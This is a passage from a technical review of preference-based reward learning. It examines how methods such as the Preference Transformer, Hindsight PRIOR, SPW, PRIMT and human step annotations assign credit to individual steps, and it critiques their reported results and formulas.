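Here *G* is the return of trajectory ξ, *h* is the hidden state and δ is the rule that updates it. A score contains more information than a comparison because it shows how good a trajectory is, not just which of two is better. However, a program with access to the true rewards provided all the scores, so the experiments don't test whether people can score trajectories reliably.

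In one task, an agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only after collecting a key. The state contains the agent's position but not whether it has the key. The model's squared error in predicting returns was 7.8 without memory and below 0.5 with an LSTM.

The LSTM version with the smallest error for whole trajectories was poor at dividing the return among the steps. It predicted a running total after each step and used the change in that total as the step's reward. Its error was 0.36 for returns and 0.010 for rewards, while the model without memory had nearly the same error for rewards, 0.011. Another LSTM version, which predicted each reward directly and then summed them, had a slightly larger error for returns (0.39) but a much smaller one for rewards (0.001). So even with exact scores, a model can predict the total well and still assign credit to the wrong steps.

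Early and colleagues also passed the LSTM's hidden state to the agent, which avoids the mismatch in the Preference Transformer. On the key task and three of the others, agents without hidden information did poorly even when trained on the true reward.

This approach has no importance weights, but it makes it harder to tell which moment mattered. The agent receives a reward of 0 when it collects the key and is rewarded only later, at the treasure, yet a person might reasonably call collecting the key the decisive moment. The Preference Transformer can have the same problem. Its vector for each step summarises everything before it, so a high weight on one step may reflect something that happened earlier.

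### Did the weights help, or the memory?

The Preference Transformer adds both memory and weights to the standard model, and it differs from the LSTM in its weights and its type of network. Retraining the Preference Transformer with all the weights equal would test their effect directly, but neither the paper nor its appendices include this test. How much the weights contributed is therefore unknown, although several other results suggest they contributed little.

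On AntMaze, the model beat the Markovian reward by 24 points with labels from a perfect scripted teacher, close to its 29-point lead with human labels. The scripted teacher weighs every step equally, so the attention weights could not have learned from its labels which moments a human finds remarkable. Kim and colleagues suspect that rewards that take the past into account are easier for an agent to learn from.

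Hejna and Sadigh found that the standard model had done badly partly because of how Kim and colleagues trained it. They tuned it more carefully on the same human labels and also trained it on shorter pieces cut from the clips. Its average score rose from 62 to 88 on locomotion and from 73 to 80 on manipulation, compared with the Preference Transformer's 84 and 75. It beat the Preference Transformer on five of the eight data sets, even though it has no memory or attention weights. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Preference Transformer because Hejna and Sadigh took its scores from the original paper instead of tuning it too. They also didn't test AntMaze, where the Preference Transformer's lead had been largest.

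More recently, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, tested two transformers on AntMaze, using labels from 100 crowdsourced annotators. Both models simply add up the rewards of all the steps. PrefMMT (2025) processes states and actions separately before combining them. PrefMoE adds several "experts", or parallel versions of the part that combines states and actions, to allow for annotators with different criteria.

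| Tasks | Markovian reward | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (2 data sets) | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Locomotion (6 data sets) | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |

These gains, achieved without importance weights, are about as large as the Preference Transformer's. The labels and some of the data sets differ, so the scores aren't comparable with Kim's. The paper is also inconsistent about the medium maze, with PrefMMT described as the best method in the text but PrefMoE ahead by 65.1 to 60.4 in the table. But both transformers score far higher than the Markovian reward in that maze and the large one, so memory alone is probably enough to explain most of the Preference Transformer's success there.

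PrefMoE uses a different kind of weight, which sets how much each expert contributes. It calculates these weights once for the whole clip, so they don't show which moment decided the choice, though they might suggest which criterion an annotator used, such as a steady gait or fast progress.

### Spikes at the turn and the flip

Weights that add little to performance could still be informative. Kim and colleagues plotted the rewards and weights for two clips of an ant in a large maze. In one, the ant turns right and heads for the goal. The reward rises as the ant gets closer, and the weight spikes at the turn. In the other, the ant struggles to get out of a corner and flips over. The reward falls, and the weight spikes at the flip. They conclude that the attention layer captures the events critical to the human decision. A later survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025),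 also presents the weights as a way to account for critical states.

The spikes are in sensible places, since the annotators' instructions covered falling and direction, and a turn and a flip could well have decided their choices. But the evidence is two clips and some further examples on video, and there is no record of which moments the annotators relied on. The network might also give a flip a lot of attention only because flips are unusual in the recordings.

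The formula for dropping a step is another reason for caution, because a spike in attention changes the clip's score only if the reward at that step is well above or below that score. This is probably true at the flip, where the reward drops, but less obvious at the turn, partway through a gradual rise.

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that the attention weights are hard to interpret because the labels still cover whole segments. On a task in which a robot arm closes a box, the Preference Transformer's rewards varied more from step to step than the standard model's, but they still differed substantially from the true rewards. However, this tests the rewards and provides little evidence about the weights.

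### Does attention explain a model's output?

Many language models that classify text give each word an attention weight and use the weighted average to choose the class. Researchers who study language had already argued about whether these weights explain the model's answer, with the most heavily weighted words being the reason for it.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words decided a model's output. They first compared the weights with more direct measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlation with this measure was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They also looked for different weights that gave the same output. In one negative review, the word "waste" had the largest weight, but moving the attention to "was" left the output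 at 0.01, so highlighting "waste" as the cause would be misleading.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) find Jain and Wallace's evidence from correlations convincing, but not their evidence from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers one possible explanation, not the only one, so finding another doesn't refute it.

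They proposed their own tests. In one, they retrained the model with equal attention weights. This made almost no difference on two news data sets, and they concluded that attention can't explain a result that doesn't need it. In another, they fixed the weights from a trained model and gave them to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. In recognising diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.75 out of 1 with the borrowed weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.40 with equal weights. The borrowed weights must therefore contain some information about which words matter.

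Both sides' arguments apply to the Preference Transformer. In the three-step example, weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 would give the same score of 1.5 as the original 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, even though they put as much weight on the last corridor frame as on the key. A clip of 100 steps allows far more alternatives, since the weights only have to add up to 1 and produce the right score. Wiegreffe and Pinter would reply that the set to examine is the one the trained model produced. One could easily adapt their tests by retraining the model with equal weights, or by giving the learned weights to a reward model without memory and checking whether it predicts people's choices better. Kim and colleagues report neither test.

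The Preference Transformer's attention weights may also be a less reliable guide to its output because its causal transformer mixes earlier steps into later ones. Jain and Wallace's weak correlations came from networks that similarly mix information from the whole text into each word's vector. When they used a simpler network that keeps the words separate, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on the film reviews. Zhang and Kashima's model also keeps states separate, so its weights may be a better guide to its own output.

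*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to find out which inputs mattered, when other methods exist for that purpose, such as removing an input and measuring the change. This objection is especially strong for the Preference Transformer, because its score is a simple weighted average and anyone can calculate how it changes without a given step. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that it didn't work as an explanation. However, they tested whether attention increased people's trust and reliance, not whether it was accurate. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, doesn't expect the debate to be resolved soon.

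These studies all test whether attention explains what a model did. Even if it does, it may not show what a person based a choice on. Suppose the ant always wobbles before it flips, and annotators reject those clips because of the flip. A model could predict every answer correctly from the wobble, and its attention weights could accurately describe its calculation while pointing to a moment that no annotator noticed.

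## Can world models or demonstrations supply the importance weights?

The Preference Transformer learns its weights from the same labels as its rewards, and the labels don't record which moments people relied on. Other methods take the weights from another source and use the labels only to learn the reward. This removes one ambiguity, because a weight that is fixed in advance can't grow while the reward shrinks. Researchers have taken weights from recordings of the agent's own behaviour and from an expert's demonstration, and have asked a language model which steps mattered. Because these weights don't come from the person who made the comparison, each method has to assume that they match what that person relied on.

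### Steps that predict what follows

Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, identifies the steps that best summarise a finished clip. They take these to be the steps that help most in predicting what came next.

The predictions come from a *world model*, a network that learns how an environment behaves by predicting the next state from earlier states and actions. Verma and Metcalf use a transformer that other researchers had built for Atari games, but remove the part that predicts rewards, since the reward is still being learned. The world model trains on the agent's stored experience, so it needs no labels or extra recordings.

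To weigh the steps of a clip, the system feeds the clip to the world model one step at a time. After the last step, the transformer predicts the next state, and its attention shows how much it uses each earlier state and action. The weight α*ₜ* of a step is the attention to its state plus the attention to its action, averaged over the network's layers. The weights in a clip add up to 1, as in the Preference Transformer, but this attention was trained only to predict states, not to fit preferences.

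### Dividing the predicted return

A step that predicts the future well can be good or bad, so Verma and Metcalf don't use the weight itself as a reward. They adapt *return redistribution*, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues had introduced for tasks where a known reward arrives late. The original method divides the known return among the steps. In preference learning nobody knows the return, so Hindsight PRIOR divides the return that the reward model currently predicts. For a clip of *T* steps, the extra loss is

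$$L_{\text{prior}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\,\hat G\big)^2,\qquad \hat G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_t,$$

and training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus λ times this one. Here is the calculation for the maze clip with the key, with made-up attention weights.

| | Corridor | Key | Corridor after the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
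| Target (weight × 2) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The extra loss is 0.26 / 3, or about 0.087. Training raises the key's reward and lowers the other two. The targets add up to the same return as before, so reaching them wouldn't change the predicted preference.

The extra loss contains no information about which clip is better. It is zero if every reward is 0, and also if a return of −2 is divided in proportion to the importance weights. When Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the preferences hardly counted, the agent learned nothing.

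A less obvious weakness of the formula is that, even with the same labels and attention, the direction of the pull depends on the sign of the return. Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point of the reward, so an 88% preference for clip A over clip B fits returns of 2 and 0 as well as returns of 0 and −2. In the first case, the extra loss raises the key's reward and pulls every step of B towards 0. In the second, it pulls every step of A towards 0 and assigns most of the −2 to whichever step of B has the most attention. A clip that contains a key worth 2 and a wall worth −2 has a return of 0, so the targets for both are 0. These problems follow from the formula, and how often they matter in practice is unknown.

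### The forerunner in a grid world

An earlier version by Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, was more direct. It turned the rewards in a trajectory into shares with the softmax function (the exponential of each reward divided by the sum of the exponentials) and penalised any difference between these shares and the attention weights. This pushed states with high attention towards relatively high rewards, whether the states were good or bad. At the time, Verma and Metcalf defined important states as those the agent visits often, a definition that Zhang and Kashima reject.

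They saw that this could go wrong when people prefer a trajectory only because something bad happened in the other one. So they trained another model to predict the preference label from both trajectories, measured how sensitive its prediction was to each state, and added a loss that pulled the rewards towards those sensitivities. They also represented each state in both models as a few readable facts, such as whether the agent was at the top edge.

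The test used an 8-by-8 grid in which the agent was meant to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right. A perfect scripted teacher preferred trajectories that were closer to the goal on average. With 40 comparisons of eight-step clips, the new method learned the desired reward and produced an agent that reached the goal. PEBBLE, the standard online algorithm, needed 96 comparisons. With clips of three or five steps, neither method worked.

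The comparison of 40 with 96 is weaker than it looks. A reward counted as recovered only if it was negative everywhere, which encourages the agent to finish quickly, and PEBBLE failed mainly because it learned positive rewards. But adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any part of the new loss, so something else in training must have made the rewards negative. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, both methods reached the goal. The new method's reward was still closer to the true one, with a distance of 0.54 against 0.82 for PEBBLE, where 0 means the same shape.

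### Results on robot tasks

Verma and Metcalf tested the 2024 version much more thoroughly, on six Meta-World tasks and three DeepMind Control tasks. They built it on PEBBLE and compared it with PEBBLE and three other PEBBLE extensions. Each score is the agent's performance divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. An agent that learns quickly therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same level later.

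| | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | Best other extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (6 tasks) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DeepMind Control (3 tasks) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Hindsight PRIOR's improvement over PEBBLE on Meta-World ranged from 0.03 for opening a door to 0.18 for sweeping an object into a hole. Results varied more across the DeepMind Control tasks. Hindsight PRIOR raised the score from 0.33 to 0.51 on the cheetah but didn't improve it on the four-legged walker (0.65 against 0.66). On the two-legged walker, it beat PEBBLE by 0.60 to 0.46 but lost to SURF, an extension of PEBBLE that adds its own labels to unlabelled pairs, which scored 0.66. There were five runs per task.

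Verma and Metcalf also had the scripted teacher mislabel pairs at a fixed rate in the window-opening task. Hindsight PRIOR did better than PEBBLE when 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels were wrong, and with 20% wrong it still did better than PEBBLE with no wrong labels. The result is impressive, but it comes from one task, and the mistakes were random rather than concentrated on pairs of similar clips.

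### Where does the improvement come from?

If the attention weights matter, replacing them with equal shares should remove the benefit. Verma and Metcalf tested this by setting every target to the average reward in the clip, and the agent did about as well as PEBBLE, sometimes slightly better. That makes sense because the standard loss already pushes every step of a clip equally. The benefit therefore depends on the shares being unequal, not just on dividing the return.

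The weights may not have to concentrate credit on a few decisive moments, though. In another test, Verma and Metcalf tried to exaggerate the differences between the weights by rescaling them to between 0 and 1 and applying a softmax, and performance hardly changed. This softmax limits any weight to *e* (about 2.7) times any other, so a single step in a 50-step clip can get at most about 5% of the return, compared with 2% under equal shares.

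Learning how the environment behaves could also help for a reason unrelated to weights. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, used all of the agent's experience to train the first layers of the reward model to predict a summary of the next state, then learned the reward on top of those layers. Their model weights every step equally. They tested two versions with different training losses, again with a perfect scripted teacher. With 50 comparisons, the two versions scored 0.66 and 0.62 on the two-legged walker, compared with 0.21 for PEBBLE, and 0.63 and 0.70 on the cheetah, compared with 0.35. On the four-legged walker, one version did better than PEBBLE and the other did worse.

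The gains were smaller on Meta-World. With 2,500 comparisons, one version raised the button-press score from 0.37 to 0.49, while the other failed because its network learned to give every state the same summary. The method helped most when labels were few or wrong, so methods that don't weigh steps can also resist wrong labels.

Verma and Metcalf tested this explanation by giving PEBBLE a different extra loss, which makes the reward model treat two situations alike if they have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. This improved on PEBBLE but did worse than Hindsight PRIOR, and they conclude that knowledge of the environment explains only part of the gain. However, they call the improvement from this loss marginal in their appendix, and the method of Metcalf and colleagues had improved on PEBBLE by far more, at least on locomotion. The comparison with Hindsight PRIOR doesn't include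 that method, which would have been a stronger baseline.

The labels for Hindsight PRIOR also all came from scripts that weigh every step equally, so the experiments can't support its central assumption about people. The results show that weights from a world model can speed up learning on these tasks, but not that those weights match what a person notices. Verma and Metcalf list a comparison with human attention as future work.

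### Predicting an outcome and causing it

Even without experiments, there is reason to doubt that the states a world model attends to are the ones that decide a person's preference. Suppose a robot scrapes the table on its way to a drawer, and a person rejects the clip because of it. If the scrape leaves no trace in any later state, remembering it doesn't help the model predict anything, so the model gives little attention to the step that decided the choice. It can also give a lot of attention to a movement the person finds irrelevant, if that movement determines where everything ends up. *PRISM* (2025) similarly argues that telling desirable outcomes from undesirable ones may not require predicting future states in detail.

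There is also reason for doubt because, in these simulated robot tasks, the latest state and action contain practically everything needed to predict the next state, so the transformer can predict it without attending to earlier ones. Verma and Metcalf were aware of this and examined the attention in individual recordings. For the platform jump in Montezuma's Revenge, the transformer attended to the earlier moment of take-off. They also report a significant overlap between the states that matter for prediction and those that matter for the task, but they judged it by eye.

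A world model might assign credit differently from a person, even one who cares only about outcomes. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) argues, for tasks with a known reward, that an action's credit should reflect its causal effect on the return. In one example, a trajectory succeeds by luck and the last action has no effect on the result, so that action should get no credit. The attention a step receives doesn't show whether a different action there would have changed the outcome.

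*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem with gambling. An agent can choose between a risky action and a safe one that is better on average. If the risky action happens to pay off often in the labelled clips, the standard model learns to reward it more. The paper instead makes the reward depend on both the action and what happened afterwards, then averages over what usually follows that action in a larger set of recordings. Hindsight PRIOR also uses what happened afterwards but does not average in this way, so if a gamble pays off and the person likes the clip, the steps that predicted the win share the credit.

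### Weights from one demonstration

A demonstration gives information about single steps, which comparisons lack. Search-Based Preference Weighting, or SPW, uses just one. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced it for offline learning. For each step of a labelled clip, SPW finds the most similar combination of state and action anywhere in the expert's demonstration and measures the distance *d*ₜ between them. It then turns the distances into weights,

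$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)},$$

and puts the weighted sum of rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. The steps closest to the demonstration get the largest weights. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how uneven they are. A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the closest step, and a very large one makes the weights equal, which leads back to the standard model. Of the values the researchers tried, 0.7 worked best.

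Suppose the demonstration in the maze goes down the corridor and ends at the key. With made-up distances and a temperature of 0.7, the weights are as follows.

| Step | Distance | Weight in its clip |
|---|---|---|
| A: corridor | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| A: key | 0 | 0.67 |
| A: corridor after the key | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| B: corridor | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| B: corridor past the key | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| B: wall | 2.8 | 0.035 |

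These weights are excellent if the person chose A because of the key. But if they rejected B because the agent hit the wall, the weights make that reason hard to recover, since the wall's reward would have to be about −57 to contribute −2 to clip B's score.

The weights also determine how strongly a label changes each reward, since the gradient for a step is multiplied by its weight. In the standard model, the corridor frames in A and B cancel out. Under SPW, the corridor has a total weight of 0.33 in A and 0.96 in B. If the model stores a single number for "corridor", a label preferring A lowers that number about 18 times as fast as it lowers the wall's reward. Most of the penalty for the crash therefore goes to the corridor, because it looks more like the demonstration than the wall does.

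Comparisons in which a corridor appears in the preferred clip can correct this. But mistakes far from anything in the demonstration will always be slow to learn. This may do little harm when a robot arm has to reach one particular result, but it may do much more when the task is mainly to avoid something, as in driving. Good solutions that differ from the expert's are also slow to learn, because their steps are far from the demonstration too.

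### Results with 100 and 200 labels

The researchers tested SPW on eight Meta-World tasks. The table shows success rates with 100 and 200 labels, averaged over five runs. LiRE, another offline method, learns from ranked lists of clips instead of separate pairs.

| Task | Standard | Preference Transformer | LiRE | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug a peg | 33 / 28 | 32 / 32 | 35 / 40 | 45 / 63 |
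| Close a box | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 17 / 26 | 47 / 41 |
| Sweep | 40 / 23 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 28 | 50 / 75 |
| Sweep into a hole | 32 / 25 | 46 / 54 | 55 / 56 | 58 / 64 |
| Pull a handle | 30 / 27 | 22 / 25 | 61 / 65 | 53 / 59 |
| Turn a dial | 34 / 44 | 26 / 43 | 45 / 50 | 46 / 48 |
| Open a drawer | 92 / 95 | 72 / 83 | 80 / 90 | 99 / 100 |
| Pull a lever | 98 / 95 | 76 / 73 | 95 / 93 | 98 / 98 |
| **Average** | 45 / 42 | 34 / 39 | 54 / 56 | 62 / 69 |

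SPW has the highest average by a clear margin. But many of the gaps on individual tasks are small compared with the spread between runs, which was often more than 10 points, and LiRE did better than SPW at pulling the handle. The difference is hard to attribute to chance on the box task, where the standard model almost never succeeds.

The Preference Transformer did worse on average than the standard model, although it had beaten that model in Kim and colleagues' experiments. It never succeeded at sweeping. The SPW paper suggests that the transformer's greater complexity may be the reason, and 100 labels are few for a transformer. However, these results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and Hejna and Sadigh had already shown how much tuning can change such comparisons.

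SPW has the advantage of a demonstration, which the other methods in the table lack, so the researchers also compared it with other ways of using one. D-REX, which adds artificial comparisons that the expert always wins, averaged 47% with 100 labels and 45% with 200. Training the policy to copy the demonstration before learning from preferences gave 42% and 41%, no better than the standard model without a demonstration.

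The demonstration could not replace the preferences either. SEABO, which rewards the agent directly for staying close to the demonstration, succeeded 54% of the time at sweeping but almost never at closing the box, opening the drawer or pulling the lever. Pure behavioural cloning closed the box 18% of the time. SPW closed it 47% of the time with 100 preference labels, so combining the demonstration with preferences worked better than using either alone.

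### Are the learned rewards in the right places?

On the box task, the standard model's rewards were almost flat within each clip, although the true reward varied a lot. The loss pushes equally on every step, which explains this better than the researchers' claim that the loss stops pushing the two clips apart as soon as the preferred one has the higher return. Their claim is incorrect because when the returns are nearly equal, the model gives the preferred clip a probability of about 0.5, and the loss still pushes at half its maximum strength.

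To measure the problem, they compared how often each reward value occurs. On the peg task, the true reward is below 0.05 for more than 40% of steps and high for only a few. The standard model gave most steps a reward of 0.4 to 0.5. SPW's rewards were distributed much more like the true ones, but too many were high. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they become more different, was 0.48 between the true rewards and SPW's, and 4.46 between the true rewards and the standard model's.

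This shows that SPW's rewards are less flat, but not that they are assigned to the right steps, because randomly shuffling the rewards among the steps wouldn't change the divergence. The evidence about placement comes from plots of a few clips, where SPW's rewards rise and fall with the true ones. A step-by-step correlation between learned and true rewards would have been more useful.

### Weighted sum or redistribution?

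A researcher can use importance weights to form a weighted sum in the preference formula, as SPW does, or to redistribute the predicted return among states, as Hindsight PRIOR does. The SPW paper compares the two methods using the same demonstration-based weights on three tasks: sweeping, pulling a handle and turning a dial. With 100 labels, the average success rate was 49% for the weighted sum, 35% for redistribution and 35% for the standard model. With 200 labels, the averages were 61%, 36% and 32%, so redistribution gained very little from the demonstration.

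The researchers think the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss. In a rejected clip, for example, the preference loss lowers the reward of every step, while the extra loss raises the reward of any step with less than its share of a positive return. The dependence on the zero point could also contribute, because the same weight can pull a reward up or down. But this isn't a test of Hindsight PRIOR as a whole, which takes its weights from a world model and learns online.

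With SPW, choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagree improved results on two of three tasks. But combining SPW with LiRE made both worse, probably because LiRE replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear function, which lets the gap between the weighted scores grow without limit.

### A trial with human labels

Unlike Verma and Metcalf, the SPW researchers also collected labels from people. Experienced annotators made 200 comparisons in two tasks, and the agents' success rates were as follows.

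| Task | Preference Transformer | D-REX | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 19% | 2% | 56% |
| Sweep into a hole | 39% | 40% | 70% |

SPW scored somewhat higher than it had in the main experiment with the same number of labels (41% and 64%). The researchers suggest that a few key states drive people's preferences and that SPW can identify them. The trial can't confirm either claim, because nobody asked the annotators which states decided their choices. The clips also came from policies of different skill, which probably made many of the choices easy. The trial does show that SPW works with human labels on two tasks, which has not been shown for Hindsight PRIOR.

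### Altering one step at a time

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, instead of a person to compare pairs of clips. GPT-4o compares each pair twice, once from the recorded numbers and once from selected video frames, and a set of logical rules combines the results. Before training begins, it also writes programs that produce 200 plausible trajectories, so that the first comparisons aren't all between equally poor clips.

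To find out which steps mattered, the system asks GPT-4o to identify the steps that caused a preference and to change one of them as little as possible. In a cube-stacking clip, it added a short hesitation before the robot grasped the cube. GPT-4o may also smooth two or three steps on either side to keep the movement plausible. It then compares the altered clip with the original, and the system keeps the altered clip only if GPT-4o prefers the original.

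This produces the kind of comparison that can separate the key from the wall, with two clips that differ in only one place. Write *s*ₜ for a state in the original clip and *s*′ₜ for the matching state in the altered one. An extra loss then compares the two clips step by step:

$$L_{\text{cf}}=\sum_{t\text{ edited}}\log\left(1+e^{\hat r(s'_t)-\hat r(s_t)}\right)+\sum_{t\text{ not edited}}\big(\hat r(s_t)-\hat r(s'_t)\big)^2.$$

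The first part shrinks as the original step's reward rises above the altered step's. It is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal and 0.13 if the original step's reward is 2 higher. The second part keeps the rewards equal everywhere else.

If the clips differ in exactly one step, this loss can only give the pair more weight. The rewards for all the other steps cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the ordinary preference loss is already log(1 + exp(r̂(*s*′ₜ) − r̂(*s*ₜ))), the same as the first part of this loss. The second part is zero because a Markovian reward model gives identical states identical rewards. When several steps change, as they do when GPT-4o smooths the movement, the loss has a different effect.

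Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that removing it clearly hurt the agents on both tasks where they tried this. They also used R² to measure how well the learned rewards matched the true ones. A value of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always predicting the average reward, and a negative value is worse than that.

| Task | Full method | Without the extra loss | Without altered clips |
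|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stack cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

This match is better evidence about single steps than SPW's divergence, because shuffling the rewards would ruin it. The full method has the best match on all five tasks. The altered clips alone had mixed effects, and on two tasks they made the match worse until the extra loss was added.

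These experiments used no human comparisons, so the results concern GPT-4o's judgements and the benchmarks' rewards. Wang and colleagues estimate that the model's labels and edits cost about $80 to $124 per task, compared with $1,000 to $2,000 for 20,000 human labels. On a real robot arm, their policies lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked a block in 6 of 10, compared with 4 and 2 for an earlier method that also relies on language models.

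The same model chooses the label, the supposedly decisive step and the alteration, and also checks the result. The check is also weaker than the stated aim of reversing the original preference. That would require the altered clip to lose to the clip originally rejected, but the system compares it only with the unaltered original. Almost any clip gets worse if the robot hesitates somewhere. In the maze, replacing the last corridor frame of clip A with a wall would also make A worse and pass the check. The reward model would correctly learn that a corridor is better than a wall, but not that the person chose A because of the key.

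## Can people point out the states that mattered?

All the methods so far are ways to infer which moments decided a choice, but it may be simpler to ask the person who made it. Someone who prefers the maze clip with the key could mark the second frame, which shows when something mattered but not whether it was the key itself or the way the agent moved towards it. They could instead name the key, which identifies the feature that mattered but not the moment. The two answers are nearly the same in a three-frame clip, but they can be very different in a clip of 100 frames with dozens of measurements each.

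### Marking steps

In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the annotator chooses between two clips and then marks the steps in either clip that they consider essential to the choice. Karalus has people mark steps rather than features because a robot's state can mix readings from several sensors, which most people would struggle to interpret.

The marks then have to influence the reward model. Karalus calculates the model's own explanation of each step and penalises it for differing from the annotator's. The explanation is based on the gradient of the reward, which measures how much the reward at a step would change if one of the numbers describing the state and action changed slightly. To make the gradient more stable, the system averages it over 16 copies of the step with a little random noise added. It then adds up the absolute values for all the numbers in the step:

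$$\xi_t=\sum_j\left|\frac1{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\frac{\partial \hat r(x_t+\epsilon_i)}{\partial x_{t,j}}\right|,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\xi_t}}.$$

Here *x*ₜ contains the state and action at step *t*, and εᵢ is the noise. The system treats *p*ₜ as the predicted probability that the annotator marked the step. With *e*ₜ = 1 for a marked step and 0 for an unmarked one, the annotation loss for a clip is

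$$L_{\text{ann}}=-\sum_t\Big[e_t\log p_t+(1-e_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big].$$

Suppose the annotator marks only the key. With made-up gradients, the loss is as follows.

| Step | Marked? | ξ | *p* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | No | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Key | Yes | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Corridor after the key | No | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Training can lower this loss by making the reward more sensitive to the state at the key and less sensitive in the corridor. Karalus also penalises the sum of all the ξₜ, reasoning that people's explanations usually mention only a few steps. The total loss is the usual preference loss plus 0.25 times the annotation loss and 0.23 times this sparsity penalty.

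### Results without human annotators

Karalus added the two losses to PEBBLE, the standard online algorithm, and tested it on three simulated robots (a walker, a half-cheetah and a hopper) with 700 comparisons each. A scripted teacher compared the clips and a program produced the marks, so no people took part. The program applied Integrated Gradients, another gradient-based explanation method, to an agent that had already learned the task.

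On average over ten runs per task, the new method learned faster than PEBBLE on all three robots. The confidence intervals overlapped for the walker and the half-cheetah, so only the hopper result is conclusive. Both methods eventually reached the same performance. With the flawed teachers from the B-Pref benchmark, the marks either helped or did no harm.

These results show that extra information about individual steps can speed up learning, but the marks came from a gradient method that estimated which steps were important to an agent that already knew the task. A person might mark different steps. PEBBLE also lacks the sparsity penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the marks.

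### What the gradient measures

The size of the gradient at a step doesn't measure how much that step contributed to the return. Suppose the reward model correctly gives a reward of 2 to every state in which the agent holds the key, and small changes in the agent's position make no difference, so the gradient with respect to position is close to zero. If only position can vary, the annotation loss penalises the model as if the key had no effect on its reward, even though the key accounts for the whole return. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of the measurements, its gradient is the same at every step, so no choice of weights could match an annotation that marks only one step.

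Judging by the formulas, the marks also seem to have a fairly weak effect. Since ξ is never negative, *p* is at least 0.5, so the annotation loss raises ξ at a marked step at a rate of at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The sparsity penalty lowers it at a rate of 0.23. Together, the two losses therefore make the reward less sensitive at every marked step, and any increase has to come from the preference loss. The marks still make a difference, because the two losses lower ξ at a combined rate of at least 0.355 at an unmarked step, compared with at least 0.105 at a marked one. This assumes that the code doesn't normalise the sums, which the paper calls unnormalised in one place and normalised in another.

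Earlier work gives another reason for caution about training models to match human explanations. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), trainers judged an agent's actions as good or bad and drew boxes around the parts of the screen that mattered. The judgments roughly identified the moment that mattered, and the boxes identified the features. Among other methods, Guan and colleagues tested penalising the agent's network when its attention map differed from the boxes. With this penalty, the agent failed to learn a usable policy on any of the five tasks, possibly because matching the boxes conflicted with seeking reward. Karalus applies a similar penalty to the reward model instead of the agent, which may be why it works better there.

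Guan and colleagues' own method instead blurs everything outside the boxes and trains the agent to value its actions the same way in the blurred and original images. When a program supplied the judgements and boxes, the agent reached near-optimal play in Pong and a small taxi game with about 35% less experience and feedback than the other methods that learn from people's judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method did no better than the same algorithm without boxes.

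### Choosing between explanations

People can also give feedback on the reward model's explanations. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose training data include dogs only when a person is walking them. A reward for stopping when there is a person with a dog fits the data as well as a reward for stopping when there is a person or a dog, but with the first reward, the car may not stop for a dog alone.

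The system starts with ranked trajectories and shows a tester how much each feature affects the learned reward in a particular state. If the tester sees that the "dog" feature has almost no effect, they reject the explanation. The system then offers another from a different reward function that fits the same data, and the tester picks the better of the two. This feedback is about features, and the state used to collect it doesn't have to be one that decided a preference.

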